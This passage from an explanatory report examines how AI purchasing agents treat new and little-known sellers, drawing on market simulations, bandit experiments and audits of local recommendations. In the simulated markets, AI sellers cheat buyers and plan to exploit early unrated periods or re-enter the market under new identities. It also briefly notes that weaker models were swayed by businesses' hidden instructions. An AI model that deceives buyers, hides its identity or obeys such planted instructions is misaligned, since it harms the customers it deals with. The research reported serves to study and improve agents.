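These preferences often outweighed the user's own requirements. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one item met a requirement that the other didn't, counting only cases where the model selected just one of them. The model selected the item that failed the requirement 68% of the time when that item came from a favored website and the other came from an avoided one. It did so 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% of the time when it neither clearly favored nor clearly avoided either website. These percentages are medians across the models and types of request.

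Some of that 68% may be reasonable, because websites can differ in delivery, returns or reliability in ways the listed requirements don't cover. The team isolated the effect of the web address by swapping addresses between pairs of equally suitable items and leaving the text unchanged. In shopping, giving the same item a favored address increased how often the models selected it by 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano, 27 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. The effect was smaller for accommodation and research papers.

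The models' preferences have some basis in fact. Among the websites that appeared most often, the models tended to favor those whose items met more requirements on average. It is sensible to use a website's general quality to estimate something unknown about one of its listings, much as Airbnb used similar homes nearby to fill in a new home's missing history. But an agent makes a mistake if it still relies on its general impression of the website after the listing has provided the missing information.

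Such preconceptions enter when information is missing. When a user asked for a product under a certain price and the listings gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing the favored website by saying that it usually had low prices. Song and colleagues tried three remedies on five models. They added the same suitable price to both listings, told the model that the website had no relation to the price, or told it that the less favored retailer was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model still chose the favored website. An even-handed model would choose it 50% of the time.

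| Model | Price missing | Same price added | Told that the website is irrelevant to price | Told that the other retailer is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

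Adding the price helped every model, by 3 to 28 percentage points, but all five still favored the same websites. Telling the model to disregard the website had almost no effect. Telling it that the other retailer was cheap worked better, but only by replacing one preconception with another that may be false. A developer who told an agent that unreviewed plumbers are usually excellent would be doing the same thing and giving newcomers a hidden advantage.

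For C, this favors the phone call over the clever prompt. If the agent asks about price, service area and availability, it has to assume less. But the call won't remove a preference for sellers on big platforms, judging by the models that still chose the favored website nearly 90% of the time or more once they had the price.

Training may have a larger effect. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shopping websites and trained three small models on examples of better and worse choices. In one version, the better product came from the same website in 80% of the examples. The models then chose that website 70% to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. When the better product came from each website equally often, they chose evenly between the two. Balanced examples also reduced an existing preference for Amazon over three rivals from between 54% and 63% to about 50%.

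A preference for long records could arise the same way. If well-reviewed sellers are usually the better choice in a model's training examples, the model may learn to pick them without weighing the other evidence. The experiment didn't cover review counts, but a developer could build similar examples in which sellers with short records are the better choice as often as their real quality and prices justify. An even split, like the one used for the websites, would be wrong for A and B at equal prices because A is the better bet.

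### Sellers on Amazon and products without reviews

In the tests so far, the agents chose among products. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked models to choose among Amazon sellers of the same item, which is closer to the plumber's case. Because the item was the same, the choice depended on the seller's price, delivery time, rating, share of positive feedback and number of reviews. Most of these sellers are unknown to the public, so fame could have had little effect on the choice.

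Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price than the other models did, and Mistral Nemo gave more to ratings and positive feedback. Without guidance, GPT-4.1-nano leaned toward high ratings and chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time. That share rose to 70% when the instructions prioritized cost.

Instructions of that kind work better than a general request to be fair. In a separate test with news articles, Khan and colleagues told the models not to favor any news source, and the models' preferences hardly changed. A household that tells its agent "don't be biased against new plumbers" may likewise get the same list as before, while "weigh price against the chance of a bad repair" gives the agent something to calculate.

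The wording of a seller's credentials can matter too. Models often attached different prestige to a news outlet when its age was given as "established in" a certain year than when it was given as the equivalent number of years. An old firm with no reviews might gain or lose a place on a shortlist depending on how its page states its age.

The most direct report on missing reviews comes from *OptAgent* (2025), a system that uses AI agents as simulated shoppers to judge whether a rewritten search query brings up better products. People who checked the agents' judgments agreed with them moderately well, but found that the agents sometimes relied too heavily on reviews "or a lack thereof", particularly for newer products, even ones that suited the request. The agents also missed details hidden in drop-down menus, so a seller could seem to lack information that was on the page. *OptAgent* gives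 examples of these errors but doesn't measure how often they occurred.

### A test for plumbers B and C

No known published test has an agent choose among service providers when some have no record and the researchers know how good each one is. ACES varied review counts but had no right answer to compare the choices with, since shoppers differ on which toothpaste is best. The unknown skincare brands had thousands of reviews, and the web listings lacked a price rather than a history. In all these experiments, the agent saw its options together, so a seller couldn't gain by replying first.

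A developer could run the missing test by hiding some or all of the ratings of plumbers with long records, as it could to check its estimates of new plumbers. The agent would see only the first four ratings of some plumbers and none of the ratings of others, along with a licence, a quote and a short description. Where there are no ratings, the listing should show this in several ways, such as "0 reviews", "new to this site" and no entry at all, because an agent that weighs evidence properly should treat these alike unless the difference between them is evidence about the plumber.

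The method of Buecheler and colleagues would then measure the agent's attitude in dollars. The developer would lower the newcomer's quote until the agent chose him half the time, and compare that discount with the one his expected quality justifies. With the earlier figures, the right discounts are 51 dollars for B and 76 for C. An agent that hires C only when he is 200 dollars cheaper than A is penalising him for missing data and costing its user money. If it hires him for only 20 dollars less than A, it is giving him a subsidised trial, whether or not anyone intended it.

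## Which sellers AI agents find, contact and wait for

A good score in such a test wouldn't guarantee B a fair look, because an agent has to find him, contact him and wait for his reply before it can compare his offer with A's. Bansal and colleagues studied these earlier steps in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in October 2025.

### How the simulated market works

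The researchers invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and customers who each wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating or a background-checked crew. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Every customer and business had its own AI agent. At the start, the customer's agent didn't know which businesses could meet the request or what they charged.

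Each purchase gets a score:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of what the customer wants, so a job that costs 120 dollars on average has a value of 240. A customer who pays 110 dollars to a contractor that meets every requirement gains 130, while one who pays 90 to a contractor without the required background-checked crew loses all 90. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases.

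When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved nearly the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when agents had to write their own queries and read pages of ten results. Even then, the leading commercial models did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores extra features. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, finding the right businesses was evidently harder than choosing among them.

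### Why more names did not help

The researchers also varied the number of search results. In the larger restaurant market, raising it from three to 100 lowered welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use.

Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business on its list, but contacting more businesses wasn't associated with better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists confuse some models about whom to contact. Contacting a larger number of unsuitable businesses also makes a poor offer more likely to arrive early, and agents tend to accept early offers.

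The market's design probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers built about three businesses around each customer's order and made sure an offer tailored to one customer wouldn't satisfy another. Most businesses on a list of 100 therefore can't fill a given customer's order, whereas most local plumbers can fix a leak.

Still, a longer shortlist alone may not help the household or the plumbers. If the agent considers ten plumbers but contacts only two or three, B and C may never hear from it. If it contacts all ten and accepts the first offer, the other nine have prepared quotes for nothing. At ten minutes each, that is an hour and a half of unpaid work, and the household hasn't compared any prices.

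### The first reply usually wins

Bansal and colleagues tested separately whether agents favor the business listed first and whether they favor the one that replies first. With three identical businesses in a list, the leading models chose each position about equally often. The order of replies mattered far more. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some settings. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least, but it still accepted 60% of first offers and 13.3% of third offers when hiring contractors.

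If the offers were as alike as the businesses in the list test, customers lost nothing when agents took the first one. The result is therefore strong evidence that agents favor speed, but it doesn't measure how much customers lose when a later offer would have been better. Suppose A's booking software answers within a minute, while B works alone and reads his messages at seven in the evening. If the agent takes A's offer and B's quote would have been low enough to make him the better choice, the household loses as much as if a filter on review counts had removed B from the list.

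Many tradespeople reply as slowly as B. If firms reply independently at the rates in Jobber's survey, an agent that contacts three firms has about a 10% chance of having two offers to compare after an hour, and about a 90% chance by the end of the day.

A developer can deal with this in ordinary software, without changing the model. The software would collect the offers, hold them until a deadline, and then show them to the model together in random order. The deadline should depend on how urgent the repair is.

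Most models compare options when they see them side by side. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, each in two orders. Five small models took the hotel listed first in 88% to 100% of cases, but the other 23 responded to what the hotels offered. But Buecheler and colleagues found that their shopping agents strongly favored the product shown first, so randomizing the order still matters. The 60% to 100% range from the reply-order test describes models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones.

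Training may also teach a purchasing agent to hear from several sellers before it commits to one. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example with the roles reversed, in which an AI agent sells an item listed at $34.99 to one of three buyers, who open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An agent without special training pursued only the highest bidder, whose limit was $25.40, and never found out that another buyer could pay $40.11. After training on simulated negotiations, the agent asked all three buyers for the list price before settling on one.

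Businesses can also try to influence an agent through their descriptions. Bansal and colleagues found that leading models mostly resisted false claims and hidden instructions, while several weaker models were more likely to pay businesses that used these tactics.

These businesses are synthetic and have no reviews, so the market has no equivalent of a seller with a short record. A contractor either meets the stated requirements or doesn't, so the agent never has to judge the quality of a repair in advance. Neither customers nor businesses learn from earlier purchases. The experiments show how B might lose out for being slow or hard to find, but not how an agent would treat him for being new.

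### Do language models try untested options?

Trying sellers with little online data can benefit a buyer who has many jobs to give out, such as a landlord, but only if the agent is good at choosing which ones to try.

Early language models explored badly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never returned to it. The only setup that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results so far, and an instruction to reason step by step. It failed without the summary.

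More recent models have similar trouble. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model to assign 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt included both helpers' records and a warning that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored. Even so, within a few rounds the models often settled on one helper, sometimes the worse one. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but much less than the upper confidence bound rule would.

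In a version where one helper was right 60% of the time and the other 40%, the Qwen model ended up favoring the worse helper in half of its runs. This fell to 23% of runs when the prompt included the formula for the upper confidence bound, and to zero when a separate program calculated the scores and gave them to the model. The model could use the right numbers but couldn't reliably calculate them. A developer could likewise have ordinary software calculate how much cheaper B needs to be and give the result to the agent.

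Making a model's answers more random is not a substitute, because it mostly changes how the choices look and leaves the underlying strategy the same, according to *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026). A model's stated intention to explore isn't reliable evidence that it will, either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models in a simulated search for useful molecules and proteins mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they expressed that intention had little or no relation to how new their next choices were.

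Longer reasoning helps models interpret evidence more than it helps them decide what evidence to gather. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons between two and 15 times, then named the unusual one. Extended reasoning cut the models' losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points and their losses from pressing the wrong buttons by 3.0. The best models succeeded about as often as people overall, and several interpreted the evidence at least as well, but every model was worse at choosing which button to press. An agent might therefore read B's record correctly once it has it, but still be poor at deciding whether to phone him.

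*Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple programs can outperform language models at this kind of task in several interactive settings. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found something similar in a simulated laboratory. Each model had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. The measurements were noisy, so each time the model had to choose between testing a new candidate and re-testing one that looked good. The table shows the results on an artificial set of candidates, where the best possible pick was worth 8.76.

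| Who chose | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 |

Three of the models spent most of their budget on candidates they already knew, like a landlord's agent that keeps sending A. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and often picked its winner after one reading, which is like calling B the best plumber in town after one good repair. But on one set of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol's picks were slightly better than the scripted rule's, although that lead is uncertain.

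Giving the model a list of candidates it hadn't tried helped most. The list reduced re-testing in all three models that re-tested too much, and two of them then made much better final picks on real protein data. A running summary of the readings changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. Choosing proteins is very different from choosing plumbers, but the remedy is easy to copy. A landlord's agent could receive a list of licensed plumbers it has never hired, with a separately calculated estimate for each.

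### Sellers and buyers over many rounds

Unlike the options in these tests, sellers respond to how the agent chooses, and they may cheat if it doesn't notice or punish bad work. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market for expert services, where the seller knows better than the buyer what repair is needed, as is often the case in plumbing.

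Four GPT-5.1 buyers and four GPT-5.1 sellers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, every buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a serious one. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 dollars and fixed only small problems, while a thorough one cost 6 dollars and fixed either kind. A successful repair was worth 10 dollars to the buyer, who had to pay whether or not the repair worked.

Even when buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, AI sellers with no special instructions chose the cheap repair for 87% of serious problems. Human sellers in an earlier experiment with the same design did so 64% of the time. The AI buyers responded mainly to low prices and did little to punish cheating. They also often chose the same seller, so each seller with any customers had about three of the four buyers on average, compared with about 1.5 in the human experiment.

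This crowding is a small example of the systemic exclusion that Creel and Hellman describe. A newcomer could benefit by offering the lowest price, but then the other sellers would have little work. Crowding is easier in the simulation than it would be in plumbing, because one seller can serve all four buyers in the same round.

When sellers had no special instructions, being able to recognise them raised buyers' average earnings from 1.61 to 2.87 dollars a round. When the researchers told sellers to maximise their own earnings, buyers averaged 2.50 dollars if they couldn't recognise sellers and 0.87 if they could, which is less than the 1.60 they could have had by staying out of the market. Buyers knew only their own history with each seller and saw no public ratings, so the experiment doesn't test whether buyers would favour a seller with a long record.

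In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added public ratings to a market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers made high- or low-quality goods and could describe them falsely. A seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from passing off a low-quality item as a good one, in which case the buyer lost $4. Ratings appeared only after a delay, so every seller began with no visible record.

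Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about their plans. They detected plans to exploit the early period without ratings in 43% of cases, and plans to return under a new identity in 63%. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter. The questions may have prompted some of these plans, but Lei and colleagues report that sellers also acted on them by re-entering the market and selling misdescribed goods. This supports Friedman and Resnick's warning about names that are easy to replace.

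A guarantee reduced cheating in another version of the market, where sellers could stake 8 dollars on a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for 1 dollar and received the stake if the claim was false. A successful challenge turned the cheat's profit of 6 dollars into a loss of 2. The table shows averages over five runs of each version.

| Outcome per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
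|---|---|---|
| Sales of misdescribed goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |

The guarantee did little to reduce cheating when the researchers had sellers discuss a price war that was cutting their profits. Misdescribed sales averaged 8.0 with the guarantee and 9.8 without it, though buyers and sellers still earned more with the guarantee.

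This kind of guarantee would be harder to run for plumbing than for the simulated goods, because the simulated buyer learns the true quality right after buying and any justified challenge succeeds. A joint that C fits today may not leak until winter, so his stake would have to stay in place at least until then.

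## What deployed services do with small local sellers

AI systems already phone plumbers for customers. Google's calls are the best-documented case, and they show how much a call can help a seller with little online data.

### Google's calls to local businesses

In 2018, Google introduced Duplex, which holds spoken conversations with businesses. Google Search began calling businesses for prices and availability in July 2025. *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* (Stein, 2025) gives pet grooming and dry cleaning as examples. Mediagistic, a marketing firm, noticed that plumbing was at first the only home service with the price-check button. PPC Land reported that Google extended the calls to categories such as home repair, beauty and pet care in May 2026.

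Two more Google products gained the ability to call businesses in November 2026. Gemini, Google's assistant, can now make these calls for users in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India, according to *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026). Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* confirms that Gemini's calling feature grew out of Duplex. Ask Maps, a conversational feature of Google Maps, has also begun to call local businesses, according to *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* (Southern, 2026). Google lists the older calling feature in Search and Maps as available only in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

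After a price check, Google emails the quotes to the household, which does the booking. For some other requests, Google will also book an appointment by phone. Google may give the household's name to the plumbers it calls. If it can't reach any of them, it emails the household a list of firms that may be able to help.

The service is free for both sides. Google records the calls, limits how often it asks a business for the same information, and avoids calling late at night. A plumber who doesn't want the calls can say "Please stop calling my business" during a call, or turn them off in his Google business profile. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) found that Google had switched the calls on by default, which annoyed some local-search consultants. That default probably helps sellers like B, because a plumber who never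 opens his profile settings would otherwise get no calls.

### What a call adds and who gets one

A call can reveal information B never put online, such as a price low enough to make him the better choice or an opening tonight.

But Google chooses whom to call from its local rankings, according to Search Engine Journal. C's lack of reviews can therefore keep him from getting the call that would have partly made up for it.

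A plumber also has to answer the phone. Only 52% of calls to home-service firms reach a person, according to data from Invoca, which sells call-handling software (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Invoca packages AI agents as Google bills missed LSA calls*). At that rate, an agent that phones four firms would speak to about two and reach all four only 7% of the time. According to Scorpion, a marketing firm, Google lists firms that don't pick up under "Businesses we couldn't reach". If so, the household can at least try them again.

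The calls reveal little about workmanship. Google says it calls to ask about bookings, waiting times, prices, stock and opening hours. It doesn't mention licences, insurance or references, so a household comparing the emailed quotes still has to judge quality mostly by reviews. Asking for a licence number would add only a few seconds to the call.

An assistant that phones a number the user supplies could reach sellers regardless of their ranking. *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, September 2026) describes an experimental "Call for Me" feature on Pixel 11 phones that navigates phone menus and waits on hold. If a neighbor recommends C, such a feature could let the household's assistant call him even though he doesn't appear in the ranking.

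### Assistants that use marketplaces and profiles

Other assistants find tradespeople through marketplaces. Thumbtack, which matches households with tradespeople, now works inside Claude, ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa+, and its rival Angi connected its app to ChatGPT in early 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Thumbtack Brings Home Services Marketplace to Anthropic's Claude AI*. A plumber presumably needs a profile on the marketplace to appear in its results. Joining is easier than collecting 400 ratings, but this route doesn't help a plumber who has never heard of these partnerships.

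Plumbers and other tradespeople can also pay to appear in front of people searching for them, through Google's Local Services Ads. Bookings made through the ads count as paid leads, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Massively Expands Booking Partners On Local Services Ads*. Newcomers can therefore pay to get started, but the ads suit one-person firms less well because Google now also charges for some unanswered calls, as Rijo reported.

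Google's Ask Maps relies heavily on business profiles and reviews. Search Engine Land's *Google Ask Maps is moving from listings to recommendations* describes a local-search consultant's test using requests for plumbers, electricians and heating firms in one area. Ask Maps usually showed between three and eight businesses. Simple requests produced an average of 3.6, and requests from people worried about overcharging produced five. Websites mattered more for complex jobs, such as upgrading an electrical panel.

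When the customer was worried about honesty, the wording of reviews had the most influence on how Ask Maps described the businesses. For B, one review saying that he talked a customer out of an unnecessary new boiler might help more than another five-star rating without a comment. But the test was small, and it recorded which firms appeared, not which were missing.

Search Engine Journal's *Guide* to preparing a business for AI points out that Google has not explained how Ask Maps decides which businesses to include. Some laws require this kind of explanation. A 2019 European Union regulation on platforms and their business users requires marketplaces to set out in their terms the main factors that determine ranking, and search engines to publish a similar description. Both must also explain how payment can affect a seller's ranking. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing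 the regulation.

C can learn from such a rule what he lacks, but it doesn't give him a place on the list, and the platform can keep its exact formula secret. The rule also fits AI assistants poorly, because the marketplace duties are written for platforms that have a contract with the seller, and an assistant that reads the open web has no contract with C. The Small Business Commissioner's notes on invisible small firms aren't binding.

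### Which local sellers assistants recommend

When a service doesn't explain its choices, researchers can ask it many questions and compare the answers with a list of every business it could have named. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, did this for 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two parts of Bali. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity answered 96 requests several times each, giving 2,208 answers. Together they recommended only 689 of the venues, leaving out 85.6%. Picking venues at random would have left out about 13%.

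Even among venues with at least 50 ratings, 72.6% never appeared in an answer. A venue with its own website had 1.92 times the odds of appearing, after allowing for other differences, and a venue with listed prices had 1.54 times the odds. Having more reviews and more mentions elsewhere on the web also helped, but a higher star rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue appeared. Among the venues that did appear, a higher rating raised the odds of being listed first.

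B's four perfect ratings would therefore do little until something else got him onto the list. A simple website with prices might help, but the study can't prove this because better-run businesses may be more likely to have websites. Norly, a firm with a commercial interest in the subject, paid for and conducted the research, but Pitenin published the analysis plan before the main data collection.

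The assistants also gave different answers to the same request. When Pitenin repeated a request to the same assistant, the venues that two answers shared averaged between 22% and 45% of all the venues that either one named. For example, two lists of five venues with two in common have an overlap of 25%, because they name eight different venues in total. These assistants therefore already supply some of the randomness that Creel and Hellman suggested, but it mostly changes which of the same 689 venues they name.

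Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, checked recommendations in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas against official registers of doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers. They also compared recommended restaurants with a sample of operating restaurants. They tested an open-weight model without web search, and GPT-5.6-terra with and without it.

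| Result | Open-weight model, no search | GPT-5.6-terra, no search | GPT-5.6-terra, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended doctors found in the register for that city | 4% | 11% | 64% |
| Recommended nursing homes found in the register | under 0.1% | 33% | 71% |
| Matched advisory firms with a misconduct disclosure (5.1% of all firms) | 39.4% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| Restaurants' review counts, compared with the typical restaurant | 5.3 times | 3.6 times | 2.9 times |
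| Restaurants' average rating, compared with the typical restaurant | +0.07 stars | +0.10 stars | +0.11 stars |

Most of the doctors and nursing homes that the models named without web search were made up, which is a reason for households not to rely on a model's memory alone when hiring a plumber. Search also helped smaller firms. Advisory firms with more than 100 employees accounted for 55% of GPT-5.6-terra's matched recommendations without search and 13% with it.

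The restaurant results are less encouraging for B. The typical restaurant already had 357 reviews, enough to make its rating reliable, yet the models favored places with several times as many reviews and hardly better ratings. Google Maps, which many people would otherwise use, also favored heavily reviewed restaurants. Those it showed for general searches had 4.8 times the typical number of reviews and ratings 0.17 stars higher. Compared with Google Maps, an assistant with web search gives slightly less weight to popularity.

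Official records may explain some of the good results. With search, the recommended nursing homes averaged 4.44 stars on Medicare's official scale, against 2.88 for all homes in the same areas, and 88% of the answers about them cited a government source. Only 1% of the answers about doctors cited one, and Ibrahim and Zaki found no clear sign that search led to better choices of doctor. If licensing boards published inspection results and complaints against plumbers in an easily searchable form, C might gain as much as the household. However, none of these audits covered plumbers, and a nursing home's public record is far more detailed than a plumbing licence.

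### Famous brands and unfamiliar names

Another problem is that shopping assistants steer people toward established brands, according to an article on ProMarket, a University of Chicago site. The article summarizes an experiment from *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025), in which 265 people each got 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items.

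People with an AI assistant spent more, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more on average, but their purchases were not rated higher. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to what shoppers saw, since Amazon's search favored best sellers and the assistants favored top brands. Small sellers usually offer neither, so the experiment is better evidence that assistants can cost buyers money than that they take sales from firms like B's.

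*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) measured the preference for well-known brands in 19,200 answers to Italian shoppers' questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. The most popular fifth of brands got between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. Web search didn't reduce the advantage. A brand that people looked up ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.89 more answers per hundred with web search and 0.87 more without it. The advantage shrank somewhat when the question came with a description of a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible. A household that states its budget may therefore hear about more lesser-known firms.

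In a second experiment, the team asked four models to rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page's average position was 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. The difference between a famous real brand and a less popular one was not significant. A page ranked lower when the model didn't know the name, much as in Chu and Hou's skincare tests. Rewriting the page to appeal to AI systems, without changing any facts, moved it by only 0.02 positions. C would do better to spend an afternoon adding his prices and service area than to pay someone to improve his wording.

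The least-known brands may not appear at all. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) covers 19 commercial sectors in American and European markets. Pitenin reports that about half of its long-tail brands never came up. For plumbers, this matters mainly when a national chain is on the list.

### Telling a new plumber from a fake one

An agent that searches harder for sellers like C will also find more fake ones. *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) studied over 100,000 listings that appeared between June 2014 and September 2015 and that Google later suspended. Locksmiths accounted for 25.7% of them, and other contractors, such as plumbers and electricians, for 14.6%.

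These trades are vulnerable because they travel to the customer, so a fake locksmith needs no premises, only a listing and a phone. Google checked new listings by mailing a code to the address. Scammers got past this by renting boxes at UPS stores, using the same address for tens or hundreds of listings, and buying cheap internet phone numbers. The locksmith quoted a low price on the phone, then pressed for much more once the job was done, and a customer locked out at midnight was in a poor position to argue.

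This scam works especially well against an agent that collects quotes by phone. Huang and colleagues describe operations with phone centers that take the calls, while B may miss his when he is on a job. If the fake firm quotes 60 dollars and B quotes 120, an agent that compares only prices will choose the fake firm. The agent should get the full price in writing and check further when a quote is unusually low. A developer could also ask households what they paid, and stop calling firms whose bills regularly exceed their quotes.

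Fake listings received about 0.5% of all listing views on Google Maps during the study. Only 3.5% of those views went to deceptive service firms, or about one view in 5,700 overall. The risk for someone looking for a locksmith must have been far higher, since few people use Maps for that. Google Research's *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps* (2017) put the share of local searches leading to fake listings below 0.5% and reported that the number of fake listings had fallen by 70% since June 2015. *Spam In, Garbage Out* (2017), a post on the local-search blog Understanding Google My Business & Local Search, objected that this could be a large underestimate. The study counted only listings that Google had caught, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't estimate how many it missed. All these figures are about ten years old, so an agent shouldn't use them to judge how likely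 C is to be a fake today.

The age of a listing is one useful clue. Half of the listings in the study lasted less than nine days before Google suspended them, so one that has survived several months is less suspicious, although the best fakes may last longer. An honest new seller only has to wait a short time to pass this check. An address or a local phone number is much weaker evidence, since scammers could obtain both cheaply.

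A licence is better evidence, but the agent has to check that it belongs to the person offering to do the work. When GPT-5.6-terra named doctors without search, 46% of those Ibrahim and Zaki couldn't match shared a name with a real clinician in another city. A scammer can also copy a real plumber's name and licence number. The agent should check the name, town and licence number against the register and, if the register gives a phone number, call that instead of the one in the listing.

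Many US states don't license locksmiths, so those states have no register for an agent to check. The agent can instead ask for an insurance certificate and confirm it with the insurer. This won't show how good a locksmith is, but a new locksmith can pass the check before doing any jobs.
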